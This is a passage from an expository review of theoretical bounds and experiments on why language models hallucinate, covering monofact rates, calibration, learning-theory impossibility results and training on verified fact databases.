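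Das and Srivastava's bound does not contain n, the number of training statements, so a larger training set cannot by itself remove falsehoods from a model that still innovates. More data may leave fewer facts missing and lead the model to innovate less, but almost all the new statements it does produce are still false. Kalai and Vempala's bound, however, can weaken as the training set grows. Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, its sparsity term must be multiplied by n. In the worked example, that term becomes 0.124, and the minimum hallucination rate falls from 0.145 to about 0.021. With 1.2 million training statements and the same monofact rate and miscalibration, the bound would no longer guarantee a minimum.

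The result is much weaker when expressed through the missing mass, because the guaranteed rate is then at most the missing mass divided by K + 1, before further subtractions. If there could be a million true statements and the missing mass is 0.2, this is only 0.0000002. We can therefore learn a great deal from the theorem about a model known to innovate, but very little about how much a model will innovate because its data are incomplete.

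### Generating statements and checking them

A model can state a falsehood even when the correct fact is in its training data. Kalai and colleagues cover these errors too, by comparing text generation with the better-understood problem of deciding whether a given text is valid.

They imagine a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, chosen uniformly from the set E of plausible but false texts. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Let V be the set of valid texts and d the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts. Then

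generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − d.

The inequality has a short proof. Because the test is half valid texts and half errors, twice the classification error equals the share of valid texts rejected plus the share of errors accepted. Every accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is no larger than the total probability the model gives them. The model gives the rejected texts the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within d. Rejected valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's total, since each has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, and rejected errors contribute the rest. Adding the two bounds and rearranging gives the inequality.

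The bound is close to the actual error rate for the one-word model of capitals. With ten countries, the model gives a probability of 1/100 to each of 100 pairings, of which ten are true and 90 are false. This probability is below the threshold of 1/90, so the classifier rejects every pairing. It misclassifies all the valid sentences and none of the errors, so its classification error is one half. Since the set of accepted sentences is empty, both distributions give it zero probability, and d is zero. The generation error must therefore be at least 1 − 10/90, or about 89%, and it is 90%. The five-word model gives each true sentence a probability of 1/10, well above the threshold, and gives the false ones zero probability. The classifier therefore labels every sentence correctly, and the theorem does not require the model to make any generation errors.

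Kalai and colleagues give a similar example of an error caused by a short context rather than missing facts. A trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model chooses the next word using only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it must be wrong at least half the time if the two openings are equally common.

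For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound close to the monofact bound that also covers prompts and lets the model answer "I don't know". It suits birthdays better than Kalai and Vempala's original bound. Each person has only 364 false birthdays, which makes the sparsity term in the original bound about 0.165 for δ = 0.05, enough to cancel the minimum of 0.145 in the worked example. The corresponding term in the later bound is 2/364, or about 0.005.

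But the later bound needs more data. Its sampling term is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that occur only once and d is 0.05, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 2.7% for a million examples and 13% for 100 million. Both guarantees hold with probability at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to 20%, so this minimum can't be raised much either.

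A revised version of the paper has since appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), where the bound from classification is Theorem 1. According to its discussion, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them occur exactly once in the training data, but language models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which occur repeatedly.

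### Why pretrained models tend to be calibrated

The bounds would matter little if no real model were calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection, pushes it towards calibration. Suppose the model gives the accepted texts too little probability in total. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would then improve its predictions. If it gives them too much, the reverse adjustment would help. When neither change improves the predictions, d must be zero. This argument assumes that the model can make such adjustments and that training finds them.

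Kalai and colleagues support the argument with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's stated probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. This evidence is indirect because multiple-choice calibration differs from generative calibration. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their own measure is impractical to compute for many models.

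The minimum therefore applies to pretrained models and does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system makes no errors but is badly calibrated. Later training can move a language model away from calibration too, although scoring rules that give no credit for declining to answer encourage it to guess.

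### Tests on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested these relationships by controlling how often each fact occurred in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each entry from the previous one alone, like the one-word model of capitals. Each training statement listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. They used a Pareto distribution to repeat some statements many times and others hardly at all, and varied its shape to change the monofact rate.

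Each model learned from 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 more. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it did not appear in the full set of true statements. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain how the hallucination rate could stay below the monofact rate.

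This agrees with the direction of the theory but does not test the exact bound. Miao and Kearns say they used the bound as a guide because the numerical relationship varied with the type of model and the data. The bigram models also made errors unrelated to missing facts, because a model that uses only the previous entry can join the cast of one film to the director of another, even if both films are in its data. Longer contexts reduced such errors, as one would expect from the capital models. When Das and Srivastava repeated a version of the experiment with invented biographies, models that used three or more previous entries rarely produced a new statement. Every new statement there was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical.

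Das and Srivastava also trained such models on 2,350 customer reviews. They asked human judges and four language models whether each generated text could be a review, and the rate of "no" answers closely followed the innovation rate. The experiment provides little evidence about factual errors, because a text can fail this test for being gibberish and can pass it despite making a false claim about a restaurant.

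Miao and Kearns next took four transformer language models already trained on general text, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer in one of several wordings. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. In the detailed results for the smallest model, T5-Small, lower monofact rates led to fewer hallucinations and faster learning.

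The researchers then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some of the training data. In the bigram models, they added one extra count for each word pair in 312 of 5,000 training statements, about 6%. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest when many facts occurred only once. Repeating every statement equally had no effect because it left all the proportions unchanged.

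Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small on biographies with a monofact rate of 27.65%. They trained it normally for two-thirds of the training period, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They say the repetition did not reduce accuracy, which they measured by asking the model to complete facts such as a person's birthday. This is true relative to the model just before the repetition. A model that continued with ordinary training hallucinated more, but its accuracy kept improving, so the repetition sacrificed some accuracy gains.

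The best time to repeat examples differed between the two kinds of model. Repeating them late in training reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. In GPT-2, repeating them at the start reduced hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages did not help any of the four models. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% reduction in T5-Small is a poor guide to how well the method would work on chatbots.

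Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about facts it has learned well, and so less likely to generate uncertain statements, which include most of the falsehoods. If so, repetition works by lowering the innovation rate. This explanation fits Das and Srivastava's theorem, but Miao and Kearns did not test it separately. They warn that a model could mention the repeated facts too often, and that excessive repetition might make it harder for the model to learn rules. They chose the repeated examples at random, but expect that choosing facts seen only once would work better.

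### Where the assumptions fail

In this framework, a statement counts as a fact if it has a positive probability under the training distribution. Das and Srivastava point out that a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. An error printed in Wikipedia would count as a fact. Kalai and Vempala say that they could define facts separately from the training distribution without changing their results, but their other assumptions would still have to hold. In particular, each unseen statement would have to be as likely to be true as any other, and the vast majority would have to be false.

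Birthdays only approximately meet the equal-likelihood assumption. In the imaginary town of 10,000 people whose archive gives 2,000 birthdays, each possible date for one of the other 8,000 people has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. But if the archive gives the mayor's birthday, the other 364 dates for the mayor are certainly false. Kalai and Vempala allow for such differences with a factor r, which limits how far any unseen statement's chance of being true can exceed the average. For the town, r is about 1.25. If the expected frequencies of unseen statements also differ by no more than a factor of r, the sparsity term in the bound is multiplied by r.

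The sparsity term can be small even when the facts have considerable regularity. With the numbers from the worked example, even r = 100,000 would lower the minimum hallucination rate by only about 0.012. For r = 1,000,000 the reduction would be about 0.12, which would remove most of the guarantee. Strong patterns can make r that large. If someone eats the same lunch at the same place every day, a model that learns the habit can correctly describe a lunch that no document mentions. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model may hallucinate less if many people eat this predictably, and that documents containing several related facts might reduce the minimum rate.

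Both main assumptions fail for arithmetic. About half of all statements of the form "a is smaller than b" are true, so false statements do not vastly outnumber true ones. The unseen statements are also not equally likely to be true once a learner has worked out the order of the numbers.

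## Can a learner say new things and never be wrong?

Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so their learner cannot distinguish a missing fact from a falsehood. A learner with some information about which statements can be true might do better. Several theorems describe when this is possible, and they seem to contradict each other because they concern different learning tasks.

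In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) give a learner n true examples and have it choose one model from a fixed list. The learner succeeds if that model's hallucination rate is close to the lowest on the list. It does not have to match the training distribution. The paper proves that no learner can guarantee success, even if the list has only two models and one of them never states a falsehood.

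In the simplest case, a learner must choose between two models, one that writes only about birds and one that writes only about fish, using training data that contain only true statements about mammals. Either everything the bird model writes is true and everything the fish model writes is false, or the reverse. The data would be the same either way, so under one of these possibilities the learner chooses the wrong model at least half the time. Wu and colleagues call this case "fairly pathological" because the data have nothing to do with either model. Their main proof uses data that overlap with both.

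### Two worlds that produce the same data

In that proof, each statement is a number between 0 and 1. Model 1 picks numbers at random from the lower half of this range, and Model 2 picks them from the upper half. In World 1, every number in the lower half is true, but only a finite set of randomly scattered numbers in the upper half is true. World 2 is the reverse. In both worlds, half the training examples come from the range where every number is true, and the rest come from the scattered true numbers.

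| | True in the lower half | True in the upper half | Model 1's hallucination rate | Model 2's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Every number | Scattered numbers | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | Scattered numbers | Every number | 1 | 0 |

The wrong model is always wrong because a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting a finite set.

Only the scattered numbers can turn up twice, so a repeated example would let the learner identify which world it is in. But with n examples and more than 2n² scattered numbers (two million for 1,000 examples), the chance of any repeat is at most one in four. Without a repeat, the examples from either world look like random numbers from the whole range.

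If a learner chose correctly at least two-thirds of the time in both worlds, it would choose Model 1 at least two-thirds of the time in World 1 and at most one-third of the time in World 2, a difference of at least one-third. But the data differ between the worlds only when a number repeats, so the difference can be at most one-quarter. So in at least one world, the learner has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing the model that is always wrong. More examples don't remove the problem, because for any n there are worlds with enough scattered numbers.

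A program that recited its training examples would never be wrong in either world, but the learner can't choose it because it is not on the list. Wu and colleagues call a learner "proper" if it must choose from a list and "improper" if it can produce any distribution. They state more broadly in their abstract that learning without hallucination is impossible from the training data alone, but this proof covers only proper learners.

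The restriction is partly realistic, because a neural network of a given design can represent only certain distributions. But the proof also requires a list that contains nothing close to the training distribution. Wu and colleagues show that if the learner's model gives every set of statements a probability within ε of the training distribution's, its hallucination rate is at most ε. They add that nobody can check in practice whether a model is this close, since the training distribution is unknown.

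### Knowing which sets of facts are possible

An improper learner could simply repeat its training data, so Wu and colleagues also require the model to be at least as informative as the training distribution. One of their measures of information is the probability of statements outside the training sample, called the innovation rate for the model and the missing mass for the training distribution. Under this measure, the innovation rate must be at least as high as the missing mass, which rules out pure copying whenever the missing mass is above zero.

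A learner can meet both requirements if it knows in advance that the set of facts belongs to a class with a limited VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This dimension is the largest number of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false. Suppose each statement is a number, and the learner knows that the true ones are all those between some lower and upper limit. Any two numbers can then have all four combinations of true and false. With three numbers, the outer two can't be true while the middle one is false, so the VC dimension is 2.

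The learner keeps every possible set of facts that contains all its examples. It then considers only models whose hallucination rate is at most ε under every remaining set, and chooses the most informative. Since the examples are true, the actual set of facts is always among those remaining, so the chosen model's hallucination rate is at most ε. With enough data, the training distribution very probably qualifies too, in which case the chosen model is at least as informative. For example, if the true numbers are all those between two limits and the examples are 12, 30 and 47, the learner can safely produce 35, which it has never seen.

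For VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where δ is the chance of failure. For arbitrary facts, d is large. In the imaginary town of 10,000 people, pick one possible date for each person. Any combination of these dates can be true or false, since a person whose chosen date is wrong simply has another birthday. The VC dimension is therefore 10,000, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 600,000 examples, apart from a constant factor. If the newspaper mentioned everyone's birthday equally often, that would be 60 mentions each, and the data would have almost no gaps left. The theorem is therefore more useful for systematic facts, where a small VC dimension lets a few examples settle many unseen statements.

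Even this advance knowledge may not help a proper learner. Wu and colleagues describe two possible sets of 100 facts that share one fact, and training data that only repeat that fact. A learner that must choose between a model covering all of one set and a model covering all of the other can end up with one that is wrong 99% of the time. An improper learner could avoid every error by repeating the shared fact.

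Wu and colleagues' learning rule is not computationally efficient, and it works only if the actual set of facts belongs to the assumed class. They compare this advance knowledge of the class to the human feedback that developers use after pretraining.

### Learning to produce only valid statements

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They call any set of strings a language, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements of some kind. An adversary chooses one infinite language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the learner must produce a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared. The learner knows the list of candidates but never learns whether its outputs were right.

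The learner succeeds if, after finitely many mistakes, every output is both valid and new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.

One example uses sequences of evenly spaced numbers. Suppose the hidden language is 4, 7, 10, 13 and so on, and the adversary shows the learner 10 and 16. The spacing must divide their difference, 6, so 22, 28 and 34 must belong to the language. The learner can produce them without knowing whether the spacing is 1, 2, 3 or 6.

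In a harder version, each language also contains a finite set of unrelated numbers. For example, the hidden language might contain every positive multiple of 5, plus 3, 8 and 41. The learner can then never be certain that an unseen number belongs to the language, because all the examples so far might be unrelated numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's strategy is to add the difference between the two largest examples to the larger one.

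| New example | Two largest so far | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, after 8 | 8 and 41 | 74 | No |
| 10 | 10 and 41 | 72 | No |
| 45 | 41 and 45 | 49 | No |
| 60 | 45 and 60 | 75 | Yes |
| 50 | 50 and 60 | 70 | Yes |

The three mistakes are new falsehoods from accurate data. They stop once the adversary has shown two numbers above 41, because the two largest examples are then always multiples of 5. The learner cannot detect when this happens, because it hasn't been given the fact that 41 is the largest unrelated number.

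For an arbitrary list, choosing the first candidate that contains all the examples can fail, as Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. If a candidate listed before the true language contains all of that language and some invalid strings as well, no valid example will ever rule that candidate out, and the learner will never move past it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead have the learner look for smaller candidates. At step t, it examines the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples seen so far. It calls a remaining candidate critical if every earlier remaining candidate contains it, and produces a new string from the last critical candidate. Only finitely many candidates come before the true language, and any that lack part of it will eventually lack an example and be discarded. From then on, the true language is always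 critical, and any critical candidate further down the list is contained in it, so every output is valid.

If the list of candidates is finite, the learner can know in advance how many different examples it needs before its outputs will be safe. Suppose one candidate contains the numbers 1 to 10 and all larger even numbers, and the other contains 1 to 10 and all larger odd numbers. Any eleven different examples must include a number above 10, and whether that number is even or odd shows which candidate is right. For an infinite list, there may be no number of examples that is always enough. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports Charikar and Pabbaraju's finding that an algorithm limited to checking whether particular strings belong to particular candidates can't always guarantee a number that holds regardless of the order of the examples.

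Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues because the two describe different settings. Wu and colleagues' proper learner must choose from a list of models after n examples, and the facts can be any set that includes the training data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can produce any string, knows that the true language is on its list, and can make any finite number of mistakes before it succeeds.

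Arbitrary facts can violate the condition that the list be countable. If there are infinitely many people, and each could have any of 365 birthdays, the possible combinations can't be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whenever the learner states an unseen person's birthday, the adversary can give that person a different one, so the learner can be wrong every time.

### The cost of avoiding falsehoods

A learner can satisfy Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition while producing only a small part of the language. With 10 and 16 as examples, the safe outputs 22, 28 and 34 leave out 13 and 19, which are also valid. In general, their algorithm may keep moving to smaller candidates. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of the outputs it should. They ask whether a learner must give up breadth to achieve validity.

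Their proof that a learner can't always identify the language also shows that it can't always have complete breadth. Suppose the candidates include all integers, all integers from −1 upwards, all from −2 upwards, and so on. The adversary starts listing the integers from −1 upwards. A learner with complete breadth must eventually be able to produce all of these and nothing below −1, since this could be the whole language. The adversary then reveals −2, waits until the learner can produce exactly the integers from −2 upwards, and reveals −3. If this continues forever, the language is all integers, but the learner's range has been too narrow infinitely many times.

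Kalavasis and colleagues extend the negative answer to a large family of language models and describe the choice as one between hallucination and mode collapse. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) also addresses the question. The argument about integers rules out only complete breadth, so a learner might still be able to produce most of a language without errors.

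Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner also uses every example it has seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

### Infinitely many wrong answers with a tiny probability

Xu and colleagues (2024) use the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is inevitable whatever the training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) restate and strengthen this theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and assume that each question has a set of acceptable answers. They prove that, for some choices of these sets, every possible program answers infinitely many questions wrongly.

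The proof relies on numbering all programs and, separately, all questions. An answer to question 100 is unacceptable if any of the first 100 programs gives it. This excludes at most 100 answers and leaves infinitely many others. The same rule applies to every other question, with the question's number determining how many programs' answers are excluded. Program 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onwards.

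The acceptable answers in this proof depend on the programs' outputs, and nothing suggests that the acceptable answers to real questions do. The list also includes a program that always answers "I don't know", so the proof counts even that answer as wrong for infinitely many questions. Under Kalai and colleagues' definition, the same program never makes an error. Suzuki and colleagues mention another proof, by Banerjee and colleagues (2024), that gives a concrete example based on the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop.

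Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many wrong answers can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A program that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but those make up less than one in a million of the questions people ask.

With enough correct training examples, a program's probability of giving a wrong answer can provably be made as small as one likes, whatever the acceptable answers are. The examples must come from the same distribution of questions that the program will face. If the developers know roughly how long the questions tend to be, they can also calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

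The program in this proof memorises the training answers and returns an empty string for any other question. Because the number of short questions is finite, enough data will include nearly all the ones people ask. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 27 characters and questions of up to ten characters, one factor in Suzuki and colleagues' formula is 27¹¹, or about 5.6 quadrillion. They show that such huge amounts are unavoidable without further assumptions about language, and say that the program is a tool for the proof, not a practical proposal.

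Xu and colleagues' theorem is about how many questions a program gets wrong, while Suzuki and colleagues' theorem is about how likely a user is to ask one of them, which matters more to users. But a program that memorises answers never says anything new, so Suzuki and colleagues' reply refutes the general claim that errors are inevitable without showing how a model could say new things without saying false ones.

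### How many discoveries per falsehood?

In many uses of generative models, people accept some falsehoods in return for new truths. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a scientific discovery must also come from statements missing from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making such a discovery.

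Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger remainder that is almost entirely false. The training data make a frontier statement more plausible without settling whether it is true, as when known materials suggest that a similar one might exist. If a share γ of the frontier statements that the model produces is true, its expected number of discoveries per falsehood is

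γ / (1 − γ).

When γ = 0.2, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is 0.2/0.8, or one to four, and when γ = 0.5 it is one to one. A model can improve this ratio by producing safer candidates, but Uzunoglu and colleagues note that doing so favours incremental science.

The rate for all new statements is worse if the model also produces some from outside the frontier. If half of its new statements come from outside the frontier and all of those are false, γ = 0.2 gives one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

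Uzunoglu and colleagues also bound the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries. In the earlier example, with a million training statements, a monofact rate of 0.2 and a miscalibration of 0.05, suppose that each frontier statement has a 20% chance of being true and that half the model's new statements come from the frontier. The expected share then lies between about 1.4% and 5.1%. Each limit holds with at least 95% probability, provided the model does not give frontier statements the same probability as statements in its training data. A higher monofact rate raises both limits, so the rare facts that lead to hallucination also allow for discovery. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult in practice to estimate how likely a frontier statement is to be true.

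To test the link with the monofact rate, they fine-tuned two open-weight language models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on known materials. Each model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure that didn't show which element went in which position, and had to give the exact chemical formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy.

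The researchers varied the share of training examples whose set of elements occurred only once, keeping the number of examples fixed. For gpt-oss-20b, they counted a discovery if any of 16 attempts gave the right formula:

| Training examples with a unique set of elements | Discoveries with the crystal structure | Discoveries without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
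| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Most of the improvement came in the upper half of the range. The rise from 21.3% to 22.5% could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. These percentages also don't show how many wrong formulas the model produces for each correct one, since a successful set of 16 attempts can include up to 15 wrong formulas.

In the genomics experiment, two models had to propose a single change to a 200-base DNA sequence that would produce specified activity levels in three types of human cell. They trained first on 20,000 examples and then on another 4,000 with written reasoning. A training sequence counted as a monofact if no other training sequence shared more than 150 bases with it. Both models made more discoveries when the monofact rate was higher, whether they had one attempt or 16. The test examples here were randomly held back from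 the same dataset, not taken from later findings.

A more varied training set could also explain such gains. To check this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 materials that always included 5,000 different combinations of elements, and varied the monofact rate from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. Repeating the second stage of training three or five times removed the effect, and also made the models less well calibrated at high monofact rates.

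Falsehoods increased along with discoveries in one test but not in another. On unseen materials from the same 2024 database copy as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more of both as the monofact rate rose, which the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98–99% of its output was new at every monofact rate. That share could hardly rise, so additional discoveries replaced falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of elements in the later materials, and note that their bounds may not hold when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. The results on the later materials therefore show that rare examples helped, but they are weak evidence for the theorems.

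The scoring may also undercount discoveries. A model received credit only for the recorded formula or DNA change, so a different answer that met all the requirements counted as a falsehood.

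## What happens when language models are trained on data known to be accurate?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that every training statement is true. Most language models learn from web text, which may include false statements, so the source of a false answer is hard to trace. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) give three possible reasons for a false answer. The model may never have seen the right fact, may have seen it without memorising it, or may have memorised a falsehood in the data. The falsehood can be new only in the first two cases.

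Falsehoods copied from training data are common enough to matter. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls them "imitative falsehoods" and lists them among the main ways training data cause errors. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a language model checked 10,000 real training documents and found factual errors in 1.81% of them. At that rate, a billion documents would include about 18 million with errors.

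*PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on made-up concepts. If a model describes one as real, the description is false and probably not copied from the training data. The models behave much the same with made-up concepts as with rare real ones. But nobody controlled what was in these models' training data, so they may have learned to make up answers from people who do so online. Experimenters have to control the training data to rule that out.

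### Is the data or the model at fault?

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to separate the two causes in chatbots that discuss a topic using a short text about it. Two linguists read 200 responses from each of three collections of human conversations that developers use to train such chatbots, and judged whether the accompanying text supported them. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each collection, and the same linguists judged the models' responses. The table gives the share of responses that were at least partly unsupported.

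| Source of responses | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 and DoHA strayed from the text more often than the people whose conversations they had learned from. CTRL, which its developers had designed to stay close to the text, strayed from it less often than people did on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42% of its responses there were faithful to the text but unhelpful in the conversation, often because it had copied large pieces of the text. Dziri and colleagues conclude that both the data and the models are at fault.

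The study can't show what the models would have done with clean data, because most of the responses they learned from were unsupported. It also counts a response as a hallucination if the text doesn't support it, even if the response is true. More than half of the hallucinations in the human responses expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. The study therefore doesn't meet two parts of the four-part test for recombination errors, because it doesn't show that the training data were true or that the models' output was false.

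### Training from scratch on a database of facts

Hron and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by training models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. They turned each triplet into a short string and trained transformers to predict it token by token. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each triplet appeared only once in the dataset, whereas ordinary text repeats many facts in different words.

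Hron and colleagues tested a model by giving it a subject and a predicate and having it complete the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the database did not list it for that pair. The smallest training set, 1% of the database, contained about 6.5 million triplets. The researchers held back 19,311 triplets about different subjects.

On this smallest set, the largest and longest-trained model still gave false answers to about 5% of questions about facts it had seen in training. On the held-back facts, no model had a hallucination rate below 50%. Many of those facts were arbitrary, such as birth dates and the names of album tracks.

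Missing data can explain the second figure but not the first, because in the first case the training set contained the right answer word for word and no wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about facts absent from the sample, so it does not cover the first figure.

Random sampling accounts for much of that 5%. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens according to their probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the error rate on seen facts from about 5% to about 1.5%, so the model had often given the right answer the highest probability even when it sampled a wrong one. But many questions, such as who wrote a scientific paper, had several right answers, and the model gave fewer of them at lower temperatures.

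For a fixed dataset, larger models and models trained for longer made fewer errors on facts they had seen. Developers usually train on web text for one or a few passes, but these models needed at least 20 passes to come close to their lowest error rates. Reaching a 5% error rate also required a model about ten times larger than a widely used rule recommends for that amount of data. After many passes, the models did worse on facts they had not seen.

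For a fixed model size and number of training passes, adding more true data made errors on facts seen in training more frequent. Adding more ordinary text usually improves a model's predictions. Hron and colleagues think this is because ordinary text repeats facts and phrases, so more of it helps a model learn them. In their dataset, every added triplet was another fact to memorise.

They also trained detectors, models that judge whether another model's answer is false. Larger detectors worked better. Larger and longer-trained language models made fewer errors, but those errors were harder to detect.

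The errors on seen facts come close to meeting all four parts of the test. The subject and predicate came from the training data, and the scoring rule ensured that the false combination was not in that data. Some combinations counted as false may be true, because a true fact missing from the database would count as an error. Hron and colleagues do not report whether the wrong objects were names from elsewhere in the database or new strings of tokens. A real song placed on the wrong album would be a clear recombination error, but an invented song title might not be. For the held-back facts, the subject itself might have been new to the model.

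The models were far smaller than commercial ones. Hron and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold for larger models, but they can't rule out that a much larger model would do better on unseen facts.

### Confident answers about unseen people

Researchers can avoid the mistakes that a real database can contain by training models on facts about an invented world, which are true by definition. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used biographies of invented people, a method they adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). In the standard version, 64,000 people each had a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program chose these at random, so no fact could be inferred from another. Some people were born on 31 February, which counts as correct because the facts only have to be true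 in the invented world.

The program put each person's facts into sentences with varied wording, and a transformer with 44 million parameters learned to predict those sentences. The researchers tested the model on each person with sentence patterns it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

The model learned in three stages. It first learned how often each birthplace, university and so on occurred overall. Its performance then plateaued, with predictions no better than those of an ideal guesser who knew these frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect people with their own facts only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

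Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who did not appear in the training data. There were 100 possible majors, so the best prediction for an unknown person gives each major a probability of 1%. During the plateau, the model's predictions were close to this. When the model started to learn facts about people in the training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people outside that data.

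The researchers detected this from the model's prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. An even spread over 100 majors gives a loss of ln 100, or about 4.61. Suppose that the model instead gives one major a probability of 60% and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining 99. For an unknown person, its favourite is right one time in 100, and the average loss is

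0.01 × ln(1/0.6) + 0.99 × ln(99/0.4) ≈ 5.46.

Either model would be right 1% of the time if it had to name a major. The second model's higher loss shows that it makes confident predictions without any information about the person.

If the model stated the answer it rated most probable, the statement would usually meet all four parts of the test. The program built the unseen people's names from the same lists as the other people's names and chose their universities from the same list of 200. The training data were true and did not pair any unseen person with a university. A guess from that list would be false 99.5% of the time. However, the evidence of overconfidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, so it does not show what share of freely written statements would be false.

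The model was less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this difference could help detect hallucinations, but that it might shrink if a model of the same size had to store information about more people.

Unlike the transformers that Miao and Kearns fine-tuned on invented biographies, Zucchet and colleagues' model was never trained on general text, so it can't have learned overconfidence from people who guess, lie or make mistakes.

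### Adding new truths to a trained model

Developers often train a finished model further on new material, which can cause errors even when the material is true. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the eventual loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

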